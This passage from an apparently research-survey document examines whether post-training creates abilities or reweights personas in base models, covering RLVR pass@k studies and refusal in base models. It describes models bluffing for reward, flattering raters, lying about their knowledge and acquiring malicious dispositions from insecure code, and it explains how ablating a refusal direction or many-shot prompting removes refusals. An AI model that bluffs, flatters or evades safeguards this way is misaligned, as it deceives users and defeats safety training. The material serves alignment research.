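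In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) use a continuous version of this equation to explain why base models imitate human users better than assistants do. A base model can imitate many different speakers, depending on the context. The researchers argue that post-training makes the model's personality largely independent of the context, so the assistant keeps one voice.

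One study compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on human dialogue. Human text was about as predictable to the base models as their own text, while the post-trained models' own text was very predictable to them and human text much less so. This is consistent with post-training shifting weight towards one persona, but post-training could also have made each persona's language more uniform. The prompts also differed, because only the post-trained models were explicitly instructed to simulate a user.

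In this notation, disposition shaping can work by changing the weights p(z|x) alone. Capability creation has to change p(y|x, z) for at least one persona, because if no persona can solve a problem, no choice of weights will help. But changing p(y|x, z) doesn't always create a capability. Training could change it just by giving an expert persona the habit of apologizing more often.

Suppose a base model has only two personas for some kind of question. An expert has weight 0.1 and is right 90% of the time, and a careless persona has weight 0.9 and is right 10% of the time. The model's accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If training swaps the weights, accuracy rises to 82%, though neither persona has gained an ability.

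Rewarding correct answers wouldn't necessarily swap the weights. If we apply the reweighting formula directly to the answers, with just enough reward to reach 82%, we get a different mixture:

| | Weight of expert | Expert's accuracy | Careless persona's accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| After swapping the weights | 90% | 90% | 10% | 82% |
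| After reweighting the answers | 41% | 99% | 70% | 82% |

Both changes count as elicitation, because the base model would already give at least one correct answer in 16 attempts about 96% of the time. But they lead to different expectations about the model's character. After the swap, we would expect the expert's other habits to appear too. After reweighting the answers, the model still answers as the careless persona most of the time, only more accurately on the rewarded questions.

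Changing only the weights can never raise accuracy above that of the best persona, which is 90% here. If the trained model scored 95%, at least one persona must itself have changed, though it might only be using an old ability more reliably.

### Fine-tuning as conditioning

Marks and colleagues describe a strong version of the elicitation view under the name "fine-tuning = conditioning". It takes literally the idea that each training example is evidence about who is writing. If the model trains on response y to prompt x, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

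p(z|x, y) ∝ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

In the example with two personas, the odds of the expert start at 1 to 9. A correct answer is nine times as likely from the expert as from the careless persona, so one correct training example makes the odds even and raises expected accuracy to 50%. A second raises the odds to 9 to 1 and expected accuracy to 82%. More correct examples would bring accuracy close to 90%, but never above it.

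The claim that training updates beliefs about one persona who answers many prompts is stronger than the Bayesian result of Korbak and colleagues. Their formula updates the probabilities of texts separately for each prompt, so a prompt that earns no reward keeps its old distribution. If training updates beliefs about a persona instead, the effects of training on one subject should carry over to others.

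Marks and colleagues discuss a case of such carry-over, in which models trained on insecure code later expressed, in unrelated conversations, a wish to harm people. They explain that insecure code nobody requested is evidence of a malicious author. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, the broader misbehaviour did not appear. In Bayesian terms, a helpful author would also write insecure code on request, so the examples are no longer evidence of a malicious one.

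Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether post-training changes a model's prior weights or its knowledge in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They trained small models on text from five artificial sources, then fine-tuned them on text from only one. They estimated both weights and knowledge from how quickly each model picked up a pattern as its prompt included more examples. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning strongly changed the weights but not the knowledge of each source. A form of preference optimization changed the knowledge too, and even made the favoured source's text less probable.

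Arora and colleagues also compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training had lowered the estimated prior weight of harmful behaviour, but prompts with many examples of it could still bring it back. This may be because a few more examples can offset a much lower prior. If each example is nine times as likely under a harmful persona as under a harmless one, a user needs only about two more examples to make up for a cut in the harmful persona's weight from 10% to 0.1%. They note, however, that formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted their data about as well, so they don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

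Marks and colleagues think the conditioning view is somewhat too strong. In the coin-flip test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the result that led to the Assistant's preferred task. Information about the Assistant's character should not change a prediction of how a user's coin lands, so we would not expect this from a model that only predicted text. The same model also changed the subject every time it was given the opening of a document on making anthrax, with no user or Assistant in it. Researchers have also found that a small share of internal features exist only in post-trained models, and that some of these are linked to refusal.

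Another difficulty comes from *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), which fine-tuned models to adopt an unsafe persona. In some runs, training changed only three consecutive layers of the network. For the same rise in unsafe answers in the training domain, unsafe answers elsewhere rose more when those layers were early in the network than when they were late. Bayes' rule takes only a prior and the evidence as inputs, not the choice of layers. A defender of the Bayesian account could reply that training only a few layers approximates Bayesian updating poorly, but would then need something besides Bayes' rule to predict how far a persona spreads.

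### Limits of the mixture

The division into personas is an assumption. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting where a mixture of this kind is exact, because researchers generate the training data from a known mixture and the model has unlimited data and capacity and trains perfectly. Web text, however, doesn't come from a known list of personas.

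Even if a mixture exists, a model's outputs may not reveal which one it is. An accuracy of 18% could come from the expert and the careless persona above, from a single persona who is right 18% of the time, or from a persona with weight 0.2 who is right half the time and another with weight 0.8 who is right 10% of the time. *Nonparametric Statistical Inference and Imputation for Incomplete Categorical Data* (2017) notes that such mixtures are never unique when each draw yields only one observation per variable and nothing else restricts them. This doesn't matter for predicting the outputs, but it matters a great deal for identifying which persona produced them.

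Several answers from the same speaker can help distinguish the mixture from the single persona. If the expert and the careless persona each answer three questions, the mixture gets all three right about 7.4% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the single persona. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) proves that, with enough observations, one can recover almost all mixtures of this type, apart from the order of the labels. The proof assumes that the number of classes is known and that observations are independent given the class. A language model's answers in one conversation violate the independence assumption because each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next.

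The ambiguity can affect judgements about honesty. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who really doesn't know. The denials could be identical, but only the lying Alice would give us reason to expect lies on other subjects.

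Calling a change reweighting also leaves open whether an ability or a disposition has changed. Let g(x, y) be any measurable property of a response, such as correctness or flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives how far the reweighting formula shifts its average:

E_q[g] − E_p₀[g] = Cov(g, exp(R/β)) / E_p₀[exp(R/β)]

The covariance and the average below it are both taken over the base model's own responses, so any property that tends to accompany high reward becomes more common, whether or not the developer wanted it. Suppose half of a base model's answers are flattering, and raters reward 60% of the flattering answers and 50% of the candid ones. If training multiplies the probability of each rewarded answer by ten and then rescales, the model gets better at its task, with the share of answers that raters would reward rising from 55% to 92%, but it also becomes slightly more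 flattering, with the share of flattering answers rising from 50% to about 54%.

The formula can even describe capability creation. Li and Liu show that supervised fine-tuning can be treated as reweighting with the reward β · log(p_demo/p₀), where p_demo is the distribution of the training examples, as long as the base model gives those examples some probability. If a stronger model supplies a proof that the base model would have written once in 10²⁰ attempts, fine-tuning on that proof is still mathematically reweighting, even though the base model could never in practice have found it by sampling.

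## Sampling experiments on reasoning

The reweighting formula doesn't specify how often a base model would reach a correct answer, so researchers have to measure this by sampling. Since 2025, those studying RLVR have drawn hundreds or thousands of answers per problem from models before and after training. They still disagree about whether the training adds any reasoning ability, partly because they count different things.

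### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models that other groups had trained with RLVR with the same models before that training. For mathematics, the starting models were Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, to AIME 2024, 30 questions from a difficult American school competition. The team sampled 128 answers per problem on most of the larger sets and 1,024 on AIME. They put no worked examples in the prompts, which if anything disadvantaged the base models.

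The trained models scored much higher with one attempt per problem. Scores rose faster for the base models as the number of attempts (k) grew, and the base models overtook the trained models on every benchmark after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Trained models that led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 with one attempt also fell behind. Programming and visual reasoning tests produced similar curves, although the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training.

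The lists of problems each model solved show the overlap more directly. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

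Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves with GRPO, a common method that scores each answer against others sampled for the same problem. They tested it at intervals on new olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and on the easier MATH500:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
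| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 training steps, while most of the loss in pass@256 came later. On MATH500, pass@256 rose slightly at first. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six produced models that scored 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model on MATH500 at pass@256. The loss of breadth is therefore less consistent than it appears from the crossing curves, and the absence of any large gain at high k is the more robust finding.

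Distillation, or fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, scored clearly above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while RLVR as developers then practised it only made existing ones more likely.

Some later work supports this view for short training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 arithmetic problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RLVR when always choosing the most likely next token, but got right afterwards. When the researchers sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29. However, they found that longer training modestly improved reasoning.

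The breadth of a model's solutions doesn't always shrink either. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested OLMo 2 1B on GSM8K at different stages of RLVR. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. But the rise in pass@256 amounts to three problems out of 128, and the study compared stages of RLVR with each other, not with the pretrained base model.

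### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by accident, and this is more likely to happen at least once in a thousand attempts than in a few. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems their models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had written at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had done so for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The samples are small but give no sign that the base model depended more on luck than the trained model did.

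Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, think luck matters much more than this. They proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning before it) are correct. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with an RLVR-trained version, using up to 1,024 attempts. This produced too much text for people to read, so an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each solution several times.

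Wen and colleagues, like Yue and colleagues, found that the base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is more convincing because those questions appeared after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorized them. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers were too unlike the training problems, which were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

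If the judge was right, the trained model wrote sound solutions to some problems for which the base model wrote none in 1,024 attempts, which would be capability creation at this sampling budget. But the judge is a small language model, and it could reject valid solutions that are terse or accept invalid ones that are polished. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. A stronger test would have mathematicians grade a sample of solutions without knowing which model wrote them.

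Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only final answers could improve reasoning. Suppose that 20% of a model's solutions are sound, and that sound solutions give the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10% of the time. Then 26% of all answers are right, and about 69% of the right ones come from sound reasoning. Reinforcing right answers therefore mostly reinforces sound reasoning. The argument fails where flawed reasoning gets the right answer just as often, which they acknowledge can happen. In their own training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

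A model's written reasoning may also be sound but have little to do with how it got its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small instruction-tuned Qwen model with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem. To see whether the model used its written reasoning, they cut the reasoning short at each point and measured how much the probability of its answer changed. They also checked whether a second model gave the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and question together.

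After RLVR, the first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without written reasoning worked about as well as RLVR. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. The gains that Wen and colleagues found on competition mathematics may therefore not extend to tasks that a model can do without writing out the steps.

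### Longer training and harder problems

ProRL, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, raised a different objection. As Wen and colleagues summarize it, earlier experiments may have trained on a single subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. ProRL trained for much longer and reported that this expanded what the model could solve.

*The Invisible Leash* later compared ProRL's model with its base model on various puzzles, allowing up to 2,048 attempts. In one puzzle, the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. ProRL's model solved every instance at the first attempt. The base model solved 14% at the first attempt, but 96% within 16 attempts and 100% within 64. On a harder version, the base model solved 58% within 16 attempts and needed 2,048 to reach 100%. *The Invisible Leash* lists both puzzles as cases of expansion. The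 harder one is expansion if the base model is limited to 16 attempts, but elicitation if it is allowed 2,048, though a very useful kind. The same comparison found shrinkage on other puzzles, including some where ProRL's model did better at the first attempt.

*MATH-Beyond* (2025) tried to rule out success that came from abilities models already had, by collecting mathematics problems that common open models of up to 8 billion parameters failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. If training had greatly extended a model's abilities, the model should solve a good number of these problems. Existing RLVR models, including ProRL's, did poorly.

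In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the findings. They argue that a model relies on what it learned first, so RLVR mostly improves performance on problems the model already handles well. To test this with full control over the earlier training, they taught a small network to recognize handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then trained it further with rewards for correct answers. The range of images it could classify shrank, which did not happen to a network that began the reward training from random weights.

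They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on easy mathematics problems, hard ones or a mixture, and measured pass@128 on three benchmarks. Training on the mixture lowered the scores by 0.9 to 5.1 points, and training on easy problems lowered them by 1.8 to 4.7. Training only on hard problems roughly preserved the model's breadth, changing the scores by +1.1, −0.9 and +0.2 points.

When the team continued the training on hard problems for four times as long, overall pass@128 fell, but it rose steadily on the problems that the starting model had never solved. The model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve old ones, so the gain did not show in the average. This would explain why long training seems to help on unfamiliar puzzles, where the model has little to forget, and hurt on standard mathematics, where it has a lot. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*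 (2026) also recommends reporting how many problems the starting model could solve but the trained model could not, along with the final score.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that such losses are unavoidable under certain conditions. Suppose a test is 60% algebra and 40% geometry, and a model picks at random between two strategies, one that solves every algebra problem but no geometry, and one that does the reverse. If it picks each half the time, its pass@1 is 50%. If training makes it pick the algebra strategy 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 58%, but the model now solves a geometry problem on only one attempt in ten. With ten attempts per problem, the original model solves 99.9% of the test and the trained one 86%.

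The theorem requires that each strategy be the only one that works, or by far the best, on some of the problems. Liu shows that a strategy that works on almost every problem can remove the trade-off. Liu also assumes that the strategies and their success rates are fixed, and that training changes only how often the model picks each one. This rules out capability creation, so the theorem is not evidence about whether real training invents or improves strategies.

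At least one company reports no trade-off between the average score and the best score out of K attempts in a large training run. In *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), both scores rose during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Yue and colleagues had hoped for better results in this kind of setting, where the model works through many steps and gets feedback from an environment. But a best-of-K score that rises during training could still be below what the base model would reach with many more attempts.

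### When every attempt fails

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, start from the groups in which every answer fails. GRPO gives each of the G answers in a group a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then computes how much better or worse each answer did than the group, which is called its advantage:

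Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For each answer, the training step multiplies the advantage by the direction of change in the model's weights that would make that answer more likely, then adds up the results.

If one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage is about 2.65 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38, so the step makes the right answer more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0 and so is the sum. The model can then improve on that problem only through what it learns from other problems. Problems slightly too hard for the model, from which it would learn the most, are also the most likely to produce such groups.

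Cai and colleagues deal with this in repeated rounds. They first sample 256 answers to each training problem in three separate runs, note how many attempts the model needed for its first success, and sort the problems into five bands:

| Band | Attempts until the first correct answer |
|---|---|
| Easy | 1 |
| Medium | 2 to 8 |
| Hard | 9 to 32 |
| Frontier | 33 to 256 |
| Beyond | None correct in 256 |

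Next, a stronger teacher model writes solutions to a few problems near the edge of the model's ability. The basic plan calls for 20 problems per round, ten from the Frontier band and ten from the Beyond band, though the actual numbers ranged from 20 to 43. The prompt asks the teacher to justify each step, check its work halfway through, consider another approach and confirm that the result is consistent. The model trains on these solutions by supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary GRPO follows, on whichever bands offer enough solvable problems while still pushing towards the edge. Cai and colleagues ran three such rounds and then tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. The changes in average pass@256 were:

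| Starting model | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.0 | +10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +14.1 | +17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −15.0 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Average | −0.5 | +9.8 |

The curriculum raised the average for every model. But the −0.5 average for ordinary RLVR includes a gain of 14 points and a loss of 15, so it doesn't describe a typical result. Each AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so a gain of 13 points on that benchmark means four more questions solved.

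At least three of the five starting points that Cai and colleagues call base models had already been through post-training. Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to judge solutions to competition mathematics, solved none of the AIME 2024 questions at the first attempt in Cai and colleagues' tests, and 16.7% of them in 256 attempts. An unsuitable prompt or a tight limit on answer length could have this effect, in which case part of the gain might come from learning to work within the test's conditions.

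The added ability may also have come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had found that distillation expands the range of problems a model can solve, and the curriculum includes some distillation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with 113 unsolved problems in the Beyond band, and over three rounds it trained on teacher solutions to 60 problems from that band. That is a small number compared with the roughly 1,900 training problems, but not compared with the number of unsolved ones. Cai and colleagues compared their method with ordinary RLVR but not with training on the teacher's solutions alone, so we can't separate the teacher's contribution from that of reinforcement learning.

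A controlled experiment makes the teacher's role more plausible. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned models on solutions that reasoned forwards, backwards or in a mixture of the two, and then applied reinforcement learning. The models that had seen only one strategy carried it over to longer problems but levelled off at about 50% to 60% accuracy. The model that had seen both did better because it learned which strategy suited which problem, without gaining a new strategy from reinforcement learning. The teacher's solutions in the curriculum could similarly supply habits, such as checking and trying another approach, that reinforcement learning then teaches the model to use at the right time.

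Alternatively, the model may already have had these habits, and a few dozen examples may have been enough to bring them out. In that case, even the teacher's solutions would have taught it little that was new. One way to help separate these explanations would be to train one copy of each model on the teacher's solutions alone and another on the same number of correct solutions that the model wrote itself.

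### What pass@k can and cannot show

Pass@k works best as evidence in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, works less well as a measure of reasoning when the answer is a short number. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would find the correct one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, and within 4,096 attempts about 98% of the time. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a success at very high k could still be a lucky guess, so it needs checking.

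*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained with a new objective, MaxRL, solved three AIME 2025 problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained model solved in 4,096 attempts each. The base model assigned the new solutions very low probability, which suggests that they differed from its usual reasoning. The researchers analysed 15 correct solutions. If those were all the successes in 12,288 attempts, the rate is about one in 800, close to the one in 1,000 expected from random guessing. Whether MaxRL added an ability here therefore depends on whether the reasoning in those 15 solutions is sound.

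A model can also fail every attempt at a problem it is able to solve. If it solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A researcher would then class the problem as out of reach, although the model would probably solve it in another 256 attempts. Some problems will therefore seem to become solvable after training through luck alone, so a study needs a comparison model given the same number of fresh attempts. Li and Liu point out that what a model can reach also depends on how it samples its answers and on the signal that identifies a good one.

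Researchers proved major theorems with AI in 2026, which shows that AI systems can reach results no one had reached before. To learn whether post-training created that ability, we would need to give the base model the same tools, search and number of attempts.

These experiments measure which solutions a model can reach, so settling the debate over RLVR would not show what kind of assistant the training produces. A checker that grades only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a proof, so RLVR could make a model more likely to bluff whether or not it adds any ability. Pass@k wouldn't reveal this change, because a model that admits when it is stuck and a model that invents a plausible last step get the same score if they find the right answer equally often.

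## Behaviour and steering tests of refusal in base models

Researchers usually test refusal by making a harmful request once and recording the model's response. In sampling experiments on reasoning, they instead give a base model many attempts at a problem and check whether any of them succeeds. Until 2024, many researchers expected a base model not to refuse, because it only continues text. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) stated that base models do not refuse harmful requests. Later that year, *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) reported the first detailed test and found that base models refused about half of the harmful requests.

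### How often base models refuse

Kissane and colleagues tested the base models Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion). They gave each model 100 harmful instructions, each formatted as a user turn followed by an empty assistant turn. The models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, so each model gave one fixed reply per instruction. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

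On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, and the chat models built from them refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. The base models' refusals were therefore already selective and common enough for training to reinforce easily.

The 48% is the refusal rate under greedy decoding, not the chance that a user would meet a refusal in ordinary use. Suppose a model's first token decides whether it refuses. Greedy decoding would give a refusal rate of 0% if the model refused each request 45% of the time under random sampling, and 100% if it refused each request 55% of the time.

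The researchers warn that small edits to a prompt can greatly change a base model's output, so the exact rates deserve little weight. The Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until they altered the chat format slightly. For LLaMA 1, they left out the usual opening description of a polite assistant because it might have led the model to refuse.

Matching phrases is also a crude way to count refusals. The program would count "I'm sorry, I don't know how to do that" as a refusal and miss a reply that only explained why the request was dangerous. Kissane and colleagues read some of the replies as a check and expected the program to miss some refusals.

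### What the refusal direction shows

To find out what happens inside a model when it refuses, researchers examine its activations, the numbers that represent the text at each layer of the network. The activations at one layer form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues averaged these points over a set of harmful instructions and over a set of harmless ones, then subtracted:

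r = (average on harmful instructions) − (average on harmless instructions)

Adding r, the refusal direction, to a chat model's activations made the model refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, the steered Gemma 7B declined and said that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction made chat models stop refusing most harmful requests. It had the same effect on the Qwen and Gemma base models, but not on LLaMA 1.

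Arditi and colleagues also ran four base models on harmful and harmless instructions. Each model's activations on the harmful instructions lined up with the refusal direction from the corresponding chat model, much more than its activations on the harmless ones did. Arditi and colleagues concluded that safety training repurposes a representation that base models already have.

Kissane and colleagues then steered base models toward refusal, using directions from the base models themselves and from their chat versions. With directions from either source, the base models refused more than 88% of harmful requests. They also refused harmless ones, so steering did not make them better at telling the two apart. The high rate under steering is evidence about the models' capability to refuse, and their disposition to refuse is reflected in the unsteered rate of 48%.

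Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether a base model's direction still works after post-training. They compared the Llama 3.1 8B base model with a fine-tuned version and with Meta's finished Instruct version. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests, and the other two refused 98% to 99%. Without steering, all three refused at most 1% of harmless requests. After steering, they refused harmless requests at these rates:

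| Source of the direction | Base model | Fine-tuned version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| Fine-tuned version | – | 100% | 98% |
| Instruct version | – | – | 100% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's direction transfers poorly to later models. The Instruct version's result fits that conclusion, but the direction worked quite well in the fine-tuned version. Another team made the fine-tuned version from the same base model with different data, so it is not an earlier stage of the Instruct version. The gap between 85% and 8% may therefore reflect the two developers' training choices. By contrast, a direction that separates true statements from false ones transferred almost perfectly to both versions.

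Kissane and colleagues moved refusal directions from chat models into base models. Du and colleagues moved them from base models into chat models, using the same Qwen and Gemma models, and found limited transfer. The two results seem to conflict, but both could hold if a chat model's direction includes what the base model responds to plus something new that the chat model depends on.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, also found a large difference between the refusal directions of the base and finished versions of OLMo 3, whose developer publishes its training checkpoints. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.155. Comparable random directions rarely exceed about half that value. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, so the base model was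 not gradually developing the finished model's direction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that, when three base models were trained with three different methods, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those the other methods produced.

A low similarity is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' finding. If a base model's averages for harmful and harmless requests lie 10 units apart, and the similarity is 0.155, the averages still differ by about 1.6 units along the chat model's direction. That could be enough to tell the requests apart, even though the base model's own way of refusing is mostly different.

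### Did base models learn to refuse from chatbots?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and web text collected since then may contain its replies. A base model trained on that text could have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's refusals. In that case, the model would have learned the behaviour in pretraining only because another company had post-trained its chatbot to refuse.

Developers themselves may also have changed the data. After Kissane and colleagues published their results, Lawrence Chan pointed out that the data for Qwen 2, the successor to the Qwen model they tested, included instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models. Google had filtered Gemma 2's data to remove unsafe text. Such filtering could raise the refusal rate without adding any refusals. Suppose a corpus contains 100 dangerous requests, of which people answered 80 and declined 20. If a filter removes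 70 of the answered requests, the share of refusals rises from 20% to 67%.

LLaMA 1 is a useful test because its web training text predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. When the researchers steered it with its own refusal direction, it often produced what they called an "incompetent refusal", claiming it did not understand or could not help. Its replies were generally poor, so the difference in style might be due to a lack of ability as well as to the absence of chatbot text in its training data.

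People often say online that they can't help because they don't know how, so a model could easily learn incompetent refusals from ordinary writing. These refusals may also have little to do with harm, because harmful requests tend to be unusual, and a weak model might respond this way to any unusual request. A fairer comparison would use harmless requests that are just as strange and difficult. In post-trained models, refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety seem to overlap internally. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that both types share a commitment to refuse, which the model then works out differently for each.

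Pythia 12B provides a cleaner test of contamination because its training data, a public corpus called the Pile, dates from before assistant transcripts were common. A commenter on the post by Kissane and colleagues reported that Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt labelled the speakers only as "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt opened by describing an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", Pythia refused all of them, although many of the refusals were incompetent. The commenter gave no refusal rate for harmless requests, so the model may have been refusing almost everything.

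Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, found that the phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, so Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, can't have copied refusals containing that phrase from its training data. The phrase occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later corpus that includes assistant transcripts, and 2,664 times per billion in the dialogues used to fine-tune OLMo 2.

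OLMo 2 1B was pretrained on about four trillion tokens from Dolma and fine-tuned on a dataset of about 0.65 billion. At the rates that Šekrst measured, the phrase would have appeared about 1,100 times in pretraining and 1,700 times in fine-tuning. Despite these similar totals, only fine-tuning made the model describe itself as an AI by default, raising the share of outputs that did so from 1.8% to 31.1%. Part of the rise came from the chat format, without which the fine-tuned model's share was only 7.1%. These results concern how a model describes itself, so they are only indirect evidence about refusing harmful requests.

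In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) tested the same model directly, and the results are consistent with the evidence above. The OLMo 2 1B base model showed little refusal on 60 harmful prompts, while each of four post-trained checkpoints refused nearly all of them. A small share of chatbot text in pretraining is therefore not always enough to make a model refuse by default. Size alone can't explain the contrast with Kissane and colleagues, whose Qwen model was smaller and often refused much as a chat model would. But Labunets used different prompts and a different language model as the judge, so the refusal rates aren't directly comparable.

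Given these cases, some refusal probably comes from ordinary human text, and the fluent, chat-like refusals of newer base models probably come from chatbot transcripts, filtering or instruction data. Pretraining data may also have effects that appear only later in training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that six models trained on different data at the end of pretraining refused at similar rates after supervised fine-tuning but diverged during preference optimization.

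### What the word "capability" leaves out

Kissane and colleagues write that base models "develop the capability to refuse during pre-training". This is true if "capability" means what it does in claims about reasoning, but it is not very informative, because almost any language model can write "I can't help with that". Given enough attempts, a model that refuses 13% of the time shows the same capability as one that refuses 98% of the time.

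The most useful finding is that, even without steering, the base models refused harmful requests far more often than harmless ones. This is a disposition, though a weaker one than in the chat models. To describe it properly, we need to know how often a model refuses, whom it refuses and what separates the requests it refuses from those it answers.

How often a model refuses depends on the character it is simulating, so a claim that a base model refuses is about one of its characters in one kind of prompt. Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% came from a prompt that described a helpful assistant and did not mention danger. Another participant in the same discussion observed that a base model would probably predict that a "henchman" has fewer scruples than an "assistant". Zhong and Li (2026) found in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that whether a refusal appears depends on the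 persona in chat models too.

We can learn little from these tests about whom a model refuses, because the requests came from an anonymous user. A developer might want a model to discuss lethal doses with a pharmacist on a hospital's system but not with a stranger who seems distressed. A single refusal rate would not show whether the model treats the two differently.

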